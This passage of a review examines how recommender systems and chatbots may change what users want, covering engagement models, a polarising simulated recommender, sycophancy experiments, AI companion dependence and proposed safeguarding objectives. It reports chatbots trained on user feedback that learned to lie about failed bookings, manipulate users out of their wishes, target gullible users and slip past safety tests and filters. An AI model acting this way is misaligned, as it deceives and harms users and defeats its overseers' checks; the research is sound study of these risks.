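Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. The platform wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

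- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise be doing in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to.

A user who visits the platform gets an expected benefit S from a session with an expected length of T items:

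S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she watched after she had had enough. If S would be negative, she stays away, and both S and T are zero. In the table, v is 3 and W is 1.

| The content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is at first | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
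| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 2/3 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |

Session length doubles in both the second and third rows, but the user's benefit doubles in one and halves in the other. The platform cannot tell from session length which has happened. If p is the only thing it can change, the content that keeps her longest leaves her with no benefit. If it raises p further, she quits, so the platform sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero.

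Kleinberg and colleagues do not conclude that engagement is always a bad guide. They prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best available content, then either it is harder to stop watching, or it holds their interest for longer but has less value per item. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They also prove that engagement is a good guide if no item is very hard to stop watching and all the items have nearly the same value. Suppose that p is never above a, and that values stay within b of some value v₀. By maximising engagement instead of benefit, the platform then costs the user at most

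2bT* + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T* is the length of a session with the content that is best for her. This approaches zero as a and b do.

Other data could help the platform find out which case it is in. It could check whether people who stay longer report being more satisfied, or whether fewer people visit while those who remain stay longer. It could also insert a pause. If many people leave as soon as it starts, they were probably watching for some reason other than wanting to.

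In the model, users' tastes are the same after a thousand clips as before. This allows another explanation of a successful clip service, besides discovery and creation: Ruth's preferences are unchanged, but she finds it hard to leave. The model also assumes that the reflective self is right. Armstrong and Mindermann say every such inference needs a normative assumption of this kind, but some people would reject this one. Franklin and colleagues note that people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

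### Asking people

Ruth could tell the makers whether she wanted this to happen. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that makers cannot tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones without this information. They say it is already hard to tell whether a system has got to know its users, its users have changed, or it has trained them to behave in ways that raise its score. Even if the makers knew which had happened, "Causal analysis alone won't cut it", because people welcome some of the changes that a recommender causes.

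Their evidence would be meta-preferences, also called higher-order preferences. Someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, but their viewing record would look the same if they were happy to enjoy it. People also have preferences about what they will want in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a cookery service that changed his taste would benefit him. The two kinds of preference need to be recorded separately, because someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. People's preferences about how their preferences change also matter. Ruth, for example, might be glad to acquire a taste for clips through a friend's enthusiasm but not through a feed that has no essays in it.

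Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something that would change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone who watched 1970s musicals for a few evenings could say this was an anomaly. But the recommender would have to predict a change in preferences before asking for consent to it, and such changes are difficult to estimate from behaviour.

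What people say is imperfect evidence too. Franklin and colleagues note that people may misreport their preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can vary with the order of the questions. Franklin and colleagues also say in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong preference for the thing itself, so a weak wish to be someone who reads essays may not outweigh a strong love of clips.

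A further problem is when to ask. If the makers ask Ruth after a year of clips, she may say she is glad of the change, but the clips may have shaped that answer too. Ashton and Franklin say meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, as when a fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But they admit that a system could try to change meta-preferences, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. Ruth's answer from before she joined avoids this problem, but she had seen hardly any good clips then and may not have known what she was refusing.

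Asking both groups in the experiment whether they would be happy to come to prefer clips to essays would help. Suppose that 20 per cent of each group say yes at the start, and that a year later 70 per cent of the clip service's users say yes, but still only 20 per cent of the comparison group. The service has then changed what people approve of as well as what they enjoy. This makes their approval weaker evidence that the change was welcome, but it does not show that they are wrong, since people who learn to love music also come to approve of loving it.

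### Whether the system caused the change, and whether the change was acceptable

A well-designed experiment can show whether the clip service changed people's tastes, and by how much on average, if its ratings or choices measure taste fairly. The experiment alone cannot show whether the change was acceptable. The same fall from 0.9 to 0.4 might please a user who had long wanted to spend less time on essays and dismay one who had built her life around them. An experiment comparing a good music teacher's pupils with children who had no lessons would also show a large induced preference shift.

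Measurements of preference change depend on a choice of baseline, so they can look more conclusive than they are. Carroll and colleagues treat the changes that occur under a random feed as "safe" and flag large departures from them for closer examination. They accept that this will sometimes flag harmless systems, since their list of safe changes is bound to be incomplete. Anyone who went further and called every departure harmful would have to explain why the preferences people form by looking at random items deserve protection.

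Finding that a system had not shifted its users' preferences would not show that it was harmless either. Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender can also do harm by keeping people from acquiring preferences they would like to have. If Ruth had joined the essay service hoping to develop less solemn tastes, a year of nothing but essays would have frustrated that hope without changing her preferences.

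## What experiments on recommender systems and chatbots have found

Few of the best-known experiments on recommender systems and chatbots both measure people's preferences before and after use and include a comparison group. Most record clicks, ratings, beliefs, intentions or other things that are easier to measure, and some use simulated users instead of human participants.

### A recommender that learned to polarise simulated users

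In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a service that recommended 30 political articles to a user, one at a time, and earned a reward for each click. Each article came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each user had a separate probability of clicking on each kind. For a strongly left-wing user, these probabilities started at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The researchers also built in a rule, loosely based on studies of social media, that showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side. No probability could rise above 0.75.

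The recommender learned by trial and error, without being given this rule. With left-wing users it learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. For the rest of the session it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, and its recommendations to that user followed their original tastes.

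Showing a strongly left-wing user right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. If the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75, fifteen left-wing articles will get 11.25 clicks on average instead of 6, while showing seven or eight right-wing articles first loses only about two clicks. In the simulation, though, the advantage was not large. A crude recommender that chose articles at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever source had done best, got a similar total. Yet the learning recommender ended up polarising its users each time the researchers retrained it. An optimiser may therefore change its users even when it could get about as many clicks without doing so.

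Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. A company could not run this comparison on its own customers, because what they see can change the tastes of all of them.

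Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarisation into their simulation, so it does not show that real recommenders polarise anyone. It also cannot distinguish a change in what people want from a change in what they believe. They use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and their model represents all four as the probability of a click.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

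Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited the algorithm that Twitter (now X) used to rank tweets by how likely people were to engage with them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers compared each person's opinions of the two sets at one time, without changing anyone's feed.

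Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. But among political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

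Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their tweets. If time spent were a good measure of what people want, they should also have said they wanted more of what the algorithm chose, but for political tweets they said the opposite. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge, though here they diverged only for political tweets. The algorithm's overall result was much better than we would expect if people disliked most of what keeps them scrolling.

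Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on people's answers would show. For each participant, they picked the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person had most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers caution that a pool of twenty tweets is small and may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that what people say they want on reflection will be more high-minded than what they click on.

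The chronological selection is also an imperfect baseline. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so the algorithm had probably influenced whom the participants followed, and thus which tweets the chronological selection contained. The study also looked at each feed at only one time, so it could not detect whether months of angry tweets had given anyone a taste for them. On longer-term effects, Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Andrew Guess and others on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. Between two weeks and three months after it began, that experiment found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. But those feelings could stay the same while a person's tastes in content changed a great deal.

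### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

Developers usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid raters, but they can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. This feedback is free and could help a chatbot suit each person better. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what such training might do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with small language models that had already been through safety training, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those with very good ratings and fewer like those with very bad ones.

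They chose four settings in which they expected trouble, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| The user confides a temptation, for example to take drugs | Support for giving in to it | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| The user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, stall, or talk the user out of the trip |
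| The user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Having done it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| The user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The failed booking is a small example of the problem that the preference-satisfaction theory raises. The chatbot cannot get the ticket the user wants, but it can still get a better rating by weakening the user's desire for the trip, for example by asking whether they really want to go to New York in such weather. If this works, the user has no frustrated desire to complain about. In the first setting, by contrast, the chatbot encourages a desire the user already has.

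Not everyone who confides a temptation would reward encouragement, so the researchers repeated that part of the experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while advising everyone else appropriately. In the main version of the experiment, the background hinted that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the result held without that hint. A company that checked a random sample of conversations would find little wrong with such a chatbot.

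Further safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when Williams and colleagues mixed in standard examples of good and bad behaviour until they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish the harmful chatbots from the original model, and always failed when only 2 per cent of users were gameable.

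The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in several settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to steer people away from booking instead. The filter had detected the lies but often missed subtler attempts to change what the user wanted.

When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Even if such text reflects how the model arrived at its reply, it is a poor guide to whether a system serves anyone's interests.

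The study's main weakness is that it used no ratings from real people. The researchers decided how gameable users would respond, and they acknowledge some settings are unrealistic. The results show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how many there are. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, because training became unstable with longer ones. So the study does not test whether a chatbot could learn to change someone's tastes slowly over many conversations, as the practice app in the earlier example did with its pupils' ambitions.

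### Flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how real people respond to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. The researchers first measured how common sycophancy is, and found that across 11 widely used language models, responses endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

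In an experiment reported in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instructed to treat the participant's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. On seven-point scales, participants who had talked to the agreeable version afterwards rated their own behaviour about one point more "right" than the other group did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their ways. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13 per cent higher.

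In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a single reply, which either took their side or did not. The effects on their judgement were larger than in the live conversations. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, about 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. Participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more and rated it higher, but its effect on their judgement of who was right was not significantly different.

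These experiments measured beliefs, intentions and ratings. Every participant received either approval or disapproval, never a neutral reply, so the results don't show how much of the difference between the groups came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them less sure. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was to blame, so some of the participants who became surer that they were in the right may have been in the right. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem if one accepts the forum's verdicts.

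Even so, the high ratings are weak evidence that the agreeable chatbot gave people what they came for. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel usually wants an outside view, and often wants to keep the friendship too. Flattery satisfies a wish for reassurance but frustrates these other desires, which the person already had. A desire theorist can therefore count this as a loss without supposing that the chatbot changed any of the person's desires.

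In April 2025, after a public backlash, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively agreeable. Cheng and colleagues had measured how often GPT-4o sided with users in a version from November 2024, so the agreeableness they found did not come from that update. The backlash suggests that people like agreement only up to a point, at least when the flattery is obvious. Participants in the experiments often described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair, so user ratings might discourage blatant flattery while still rewarding the kind that people mistake for an honest opinion.

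### How common such conversations are

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants might weaken people's hold on their own judgement, examines 1.5 million interactions that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, outside the laboratory from 12 to 19 December 2025. The most serious patterns were rare. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

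The risk was also concentrated in certain subjects. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of interactions and posed very little risk, while the high-risk subjects made up a smaller share of use. The average risk over all users can therefore be low even if the risk in conversations about more personal matters is high, much as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. But a vulnerable user will not necessarily reward a chatbot for harmful advice, so the figure of one in 300 is not an estimate of how many real users resemble the simulated 2 per cent.

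Most of these estimates concern the potential for harm. Signs of actual harm were less common but followed similar patterns. Transcripts also usually don't show whether talking to a chatbot changed what someone wanted.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to measuring a change in what people want. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how strongly they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotion, claiming experiences of their own and showing a personal interest. The researchers controlled this behaviour precisely by adding or subtracting different amounts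 of a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in the model's internal activity.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, after the first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was, after the twentieth conversation | +4 |
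| How helpful it was, on average | +0.2 (no significant difference) |
| Sadness when the conversations ended, on average | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future, at the end of the month | +5.8 |

The first two rows show that early ratings can exaggerate the difference between versions of a chatbot. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation would conclude that seeking a relationship made the chatbot much more engaging. By the end of the month, nearly two thirds of that advantage had gone, partly because people found the friendlier versions less engaging over time and partly because they found the colder ones more so. The friendlier versions were still somewhat more engaging.

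People liked moderately friendly versions of the chatbot more than the friendliest one, and became more attached to them. This fits the backlash against the GPT-4o update. According to Kirk and colleagues, typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to the level of friendliness that had the greatest effect.

The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month of conversations, and found no significant difference between people who had used friendlier and colder versions of the chatbot. People randomly assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss British politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the researchers suggest that they missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm.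 This last comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it). The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can want something without liking it. Kirk and colleagues tracked participants' liking by how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot, and their wanting by how sad they were when conversations ended. For 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency.

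Some users would show this pattern by chance if their answers merely fluctuated from week to week, so the figure does not mean that 23 per cent became dependent. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was about one more for every 11.

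The pattern has some bearing on Heathwood's doubt that anyone could crave Parfit's drug, get it and take no pleasure in it. It suggests that desire and enjoyment can move in opposite directions in ordinary life within a few weeks. If so, giving people more of what they increasingly want could benefit them less and less on Heathwood's view, which counts only what genuinely attracts them. But nothing in this experiment is as extreme as the drug case, since people whose liking fell may still have enjoyed the conversations. Sadness at the end of a conversation is also a rough measure of either kind of desire.

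The last row of the table is the best evidence in these studies that a system changed people's preferences. People were randomly assigned to the versions, and the analysis took into account how interested they had said they were in AI companionship before the experiment. In the terms used for recommender systems, the 5.8 points are an induced preference shift. Repeated use seems to matter, because in a separate study of 1,506 people, the friendliness of a single conversation made no significant difference to their interest in AI companionship a month later.

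The comparison is with a colder chatbot, however, not with having no chatbot. Part of the difference may have arisen because the colder versions put people off the idea of an AI companion. Participants also answered as their daily conversations were ending, when their sadness about losing the chatbot rose most. The result was less clear when they were offered extra time at that point to say goodbye to the chatbot. 44 per cent took it, but on average those with friendlier versions were no more likely to do so than those with colder ones.

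A preference of this kind is also much less central to a person's life than the ambitions and attachments at stake in Faith's pill or Ruth's tea. After a month of friendly conversations, someone may be more inclined to seek an AI companion while still caring about the same people and pursuing the same goals. To find out whether a system had changed a person's ambitions and attachments, researchers would have to ask about them directly, and again long after the person had stopped using it. The results from Twitter, the advice experiments and the month of conversations do not settle that question. They do give good reason to think that people can approve of a system, or keep using it, when it is not giving them what they would want on reflection, whether or not their deepest desires have changed.

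## Objectives and rules meant to protect users' preferences

Since a system can win people's approval by changing them, some researchers have proposed scoring systems on something other than current approval, or limiting how much a system may change anyone. Developers and legislators have written rules in ordinary language with a similar purpose. Most of these proposals compare the user with another version of that person, such as the person at sign-up or the person they would have been without the system. How well the proposals protect users depends largely on which version they choose.

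### Penalising distance from a trusted course

Carroll and colleagues, whose 2022 model predicts how a recommender would change its users' preferences, also proposed training recommenders to avoid changes far from a set that the designers trust. Their training objective values each item a user chooses in three ways and adds the results:

score = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

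The natural preferences are those the user would have had by then with a feed of random items.

Ruth might join either of the two services, and we assume that a random feed would have left her tastes unchanged. Her current ratings would be 0.9 for an essay if she still loves essays, and 0.9 for a clip if she has come to love clips. The three-part score is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7 for the essay but only 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.5 for the clip. Because ratings stop at 1, the clip could not score above 1.6, however much she came to love clips. On a scale without a ceiling, a strong enough craving could outweigh the other two terms.

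Carroll and colleagues tested the objective on simulated users who began with similar tastes. They made users with certain other tastes choose less erratically, which made those users easier to engage. A recommender could therefore gain by moving people towards those tastes. The table shows the total value of what users chose.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
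|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long run, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender without the penalty got the most engagement, but the content it showed had negative value by users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised recommender does well in the last two columns, as expected, because the researchers trained it on those measures. The more useful finding is that the method still worked when they replaced the true rules governing the simulated users with their predictive model. Under that model, the unpenalised recommender's combined score was overestimated at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but the penalised one still scored higher.

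Carroll and colleagues present this as a first step and warn that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The objective can also miss the loss of a preference, because it values only the items people choose. Suppose Ruth had originally rated essays and clips 0.9 each, and a service showed her only clips until she could no longer bear to read an essay. Every clip would still be worth 0.9 by all three standards, so the service would get the highest available score even though it had destroyed her enjoyment of essays.

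### Removing the reward for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing the objective a system learns from so that its choices cannot affect its reward by changing users' tastes. Designers first mark part of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The system then scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

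The app that collected stars for a year gained from setting easy tunes only because Ruth's ambition faded and her ratings rose. If the designers use her first-week tastes as the default, easy tunes earn one star a day all year, for a total of 365. Difficult studies still earn 1,095, so the app gets more stars by setting those.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice-cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. A short path would bring a reward of 10, but a person stands in the way, beside a river. An ordinary optimiser pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the robot gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. But if the person happens to fall in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. An app of this kind would likewise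 have no incentive to weaken Ruth's ambition, but it would adapt if she lost interest on her own.

A path-specific objective handles the case of Charlie, in which some of the eight standards compared earlier fail. A system could get Charlie to drink more water by making him anxious. Under this objective, the system works out how much he would drink with his preferences as they would otherwise have been, and gets no credit for the extra water. The objective resembles Dietz's choice-relative theory, on which nobody has reason to create a desire for the sake of satisfying it, and so it has the same drawback. A music app for beginners would get no credit for getting a bored child to love music.

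Removing a system's incentive to change users' preferences protects them only if what the system does for other reasons is harmless to them. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They tested path-specific objectives in a setting without it, Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The objectives slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because an accurate recommender keeps returning to the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of rotating learners between environments slowed the drift at first, but eventually caused more drift by making the learners more accurate.

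In a worse case, the articles that most interest a person, given their present outlook, are also the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender could then radicalise its readers simply by choosing the articles that interest them most, even if it gained nothing from the change. Another difficulty is practical. Designers generally cannot determine by experiment how much of a system's reward over many steps results from changes in its users, so they have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions about how tastes develop.

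### What the person would want if the system did nothing

Farquhar and colleagues make a system indifferent to changes in its users' preferences, whereas Max Harms would penalise it for causing them. In *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), Harms tries to describe mathematically a corrigible AI, one that helps the people it serves to correct it. Such an AI should not manipulate those people, but he does not know how to distinguish manipulation from good advice. As a stopgap, he compares what they would value if the AI followed its plan with what they would value if it did nothing, and penalises the difference. He concedes that the penalty discourages the AI even from talking to someone about the history of philosophy.

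In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes objects that Harms understates the problem, since even plain facts change what people want. If an AI told Ruth that the famous teacher's method damages his pupils' hands, she would no longer want lessons with him, so the penalty would count against telling her.

Byrnes later added that his objection may be overstated. A natural reply to it is that Ruth wanted those lessons in order to play well, so if the comparison covers only what she wants for its own sake, the warning doesn't change any of the preferences being compared. This reply works for the teacher example but not for the philosophy example, because someone who reads about how people in other centuries lived may come to care about different things altogether without having believed anything false beforehand.

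The baseline also includes whatever other people would do to the user. Suppose an AI learns that Ruth's teacher is drugging her tea, and that she will come to love the ukulele if the AI does nothing. Warning her would then move her away from the baseline. If the AI had already spoiled the teacher's plan by accident, it could even reduce its penalty by making her love the ukulele. Harms suggests comparing over one short step instead, by asking what the person would value if the AI froze for the next minute. The AI could then warn Ruth or help her avoid the teacher. But influence is often slow, so this comparison can miss it. An app that takes a month to wear down an ambition may do almost nothing to it in any one minute, and the effect of an exercise may appear only after the minute is over.

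### Limits on how preferences develop

Under Kanwal and Tran's proposal to regulate how preferences develop, a system tries to improve a person's well-being using only policies that satisfy certain constraints. Well-being here includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, so a strict desire theorist would have to change the goal before adopting the proposal.

Some constraints concern the person's mind as a whole. Conflict between the layers of their preferences, from passing wants to lasting values, must stay below a set level. Errors in the factual beliefs that shape their preferences must not be likely to grow. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open, as an app might keep Ruth practising both the violin and the ukulele while she decides. These limits would prohibit a teacher from telling her that ambitious musicians always end up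 miserable, but not from persuading her that ambition is vanity, because Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave moral disagreement out of the rule about error.

Another constraint limits influence directly. At each step *t*, designers measure the distance Δ(*t*) between the preferences they expect the person to have with the system and those they expect under some reference policy. They cap the distance at any one step and also the total:

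Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

B is an influence budget. The reference policy can be something other than inaction. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the comparison, which would allow an app to inspire a love of music about as much as a good teacher does.

Adding up the distances treats a small lasting change in preferences as much more serious than a large brief one, even if the lasting change is welcome. Suppose one app raises Ruth's liking for string quartets by 0.1 for ten years, and another gives her a four-week craze for a game, raising her liking for it by 0.9. With weekly steps, the quartets use up 520 × 0.1 = 52 units of the budget and the craze only 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, though the cap on each step may still stop the craze. Comparing expected preferences can also hide large effects. If a system were equally likely to make Ruth adore clips or detest them, her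 expected liking for clips might not change.

Kanwal and Tran also require that the person endorse the outcome on reflection, and they measure this by the preferences the person has at the end. Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist, would easily pass this test. Only the other constraints could protect him, and their strength depends on numbers and baselines that the proposal leaves open. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices are partly moral. They add that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, since the person may need help to change.

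### Endorsement on reflection

Developers state the idea more plainly in their own documents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model to behave. It says people may rely on Claude in ways that they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if the person has said that they want to improve their own skills. Anthropic also tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses, and to treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own".

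OpenAI's rule fits a chatbot that secretly promotes a product or a political cause. It is harder to apply to an optimiser that changes people only because doing so raises its ratings. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips when its booking tool failed. Its developers gave it the aim of earning higher ratings in order to make it helpful, though one could still call that aim its agenda.

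Anthropic's test depends on which version of the user reflects. Ruth can reflect before she starts using a system, after it has changed her, or in an imagined state in which it never influenced her. Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed, so he thinks people should make the judgement beforehand. This protects Ruth from a system that would manufacture her consent, but it makes her earlier judgement final even though she may not know what she is refusing.

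A commenter on Byrnes's post describes a more elaborate answer, which the Alignment Research Center sketched in an appendix to one of its reports. As the commenter understands it, an AI should take an action only if the person's possible future selves approve on the whole, including the selves who would exist if the AI acted differently. For example, the AI would not show someone an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants to fill the world with paperclips. The self who had seen it would approve, but most of the others would be appalled to learn what the world would then look like. Unlike ParetoUD, which lets any possible set of preferences veto a policy, this rule lets the AI discount a few eccentric selves.

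The answer then depends on how one counts the person's future selves. The commenter imagines a single experience that would make someone care much more about cats than about dogs, an effect that no other experience would reverse. If half of the imagined futures include this experience, the average preference of the future selves shifts halfway towards cats. If arranging the experience takes unusual effort, perhaps far fewer of the futures should include it, and the average hardly changes. The person's own reflection doesn't determine which futures to imagine.

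In everyday use, moreover, the model guesses what users would endorse on reflection, without anyone actually reflecting. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always described their harmful advice as good for the user in their written reasoning. An endorsement rule can therefore guide a model that already tends to act in its users' interests, but it offers little protection against training that rewards flattering guesses.

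### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target of alignment. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. People already judge one another by such standards. A good violin teacher may make a pupil enthusiastic about the instrument and may tell her frankly that she will never play professionally, but may not drug her. Parents can judge the teacher by these norms without working out how satisfied the pupil would be in each possible future.

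This is an advantage over proposals that rely on a score, because a prohibition on drugging pupils holds however much the drugged pupils would love the ukulele. Norms can also distinguish cases that a formula based on ratings treats as identical. Carroll and colleagues gave Bob and the tired Diana the same numbers, but a personal trainer's role includes urging reluctant people to exercise, while a news service's role does not include converting its readers to conspiracy theories.

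But people still have to find the norms and agree on them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital where nurses may put more weight on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment. Both professions accept the same broad principles, but an average of their preferences might suit neither. Li also cites a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, which found that the rules people discussed for AI differed from the rules developers had written. Li warns that trying to fix this by asking such groups directly could increase inequality, because some communities are much better equipped than others to organise and make their views known.

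Agreement also depends on preferences, because people negotiate on the basis of what they want and what they find acceptable, and AI systems may have influenced both. If every pupil in a town learned from an app that favoured easy tunes, they might come to think that a music teacher owes pupils less, and the town might sincerely agree to norms that the app already met. Byrnes fears an extreme version of this, in which a highly capable AI has the goals of maximising pleasure in the world and respecting social norms. It might maximise pleasure by shifting the norms a little at a time, without ever breaking one.

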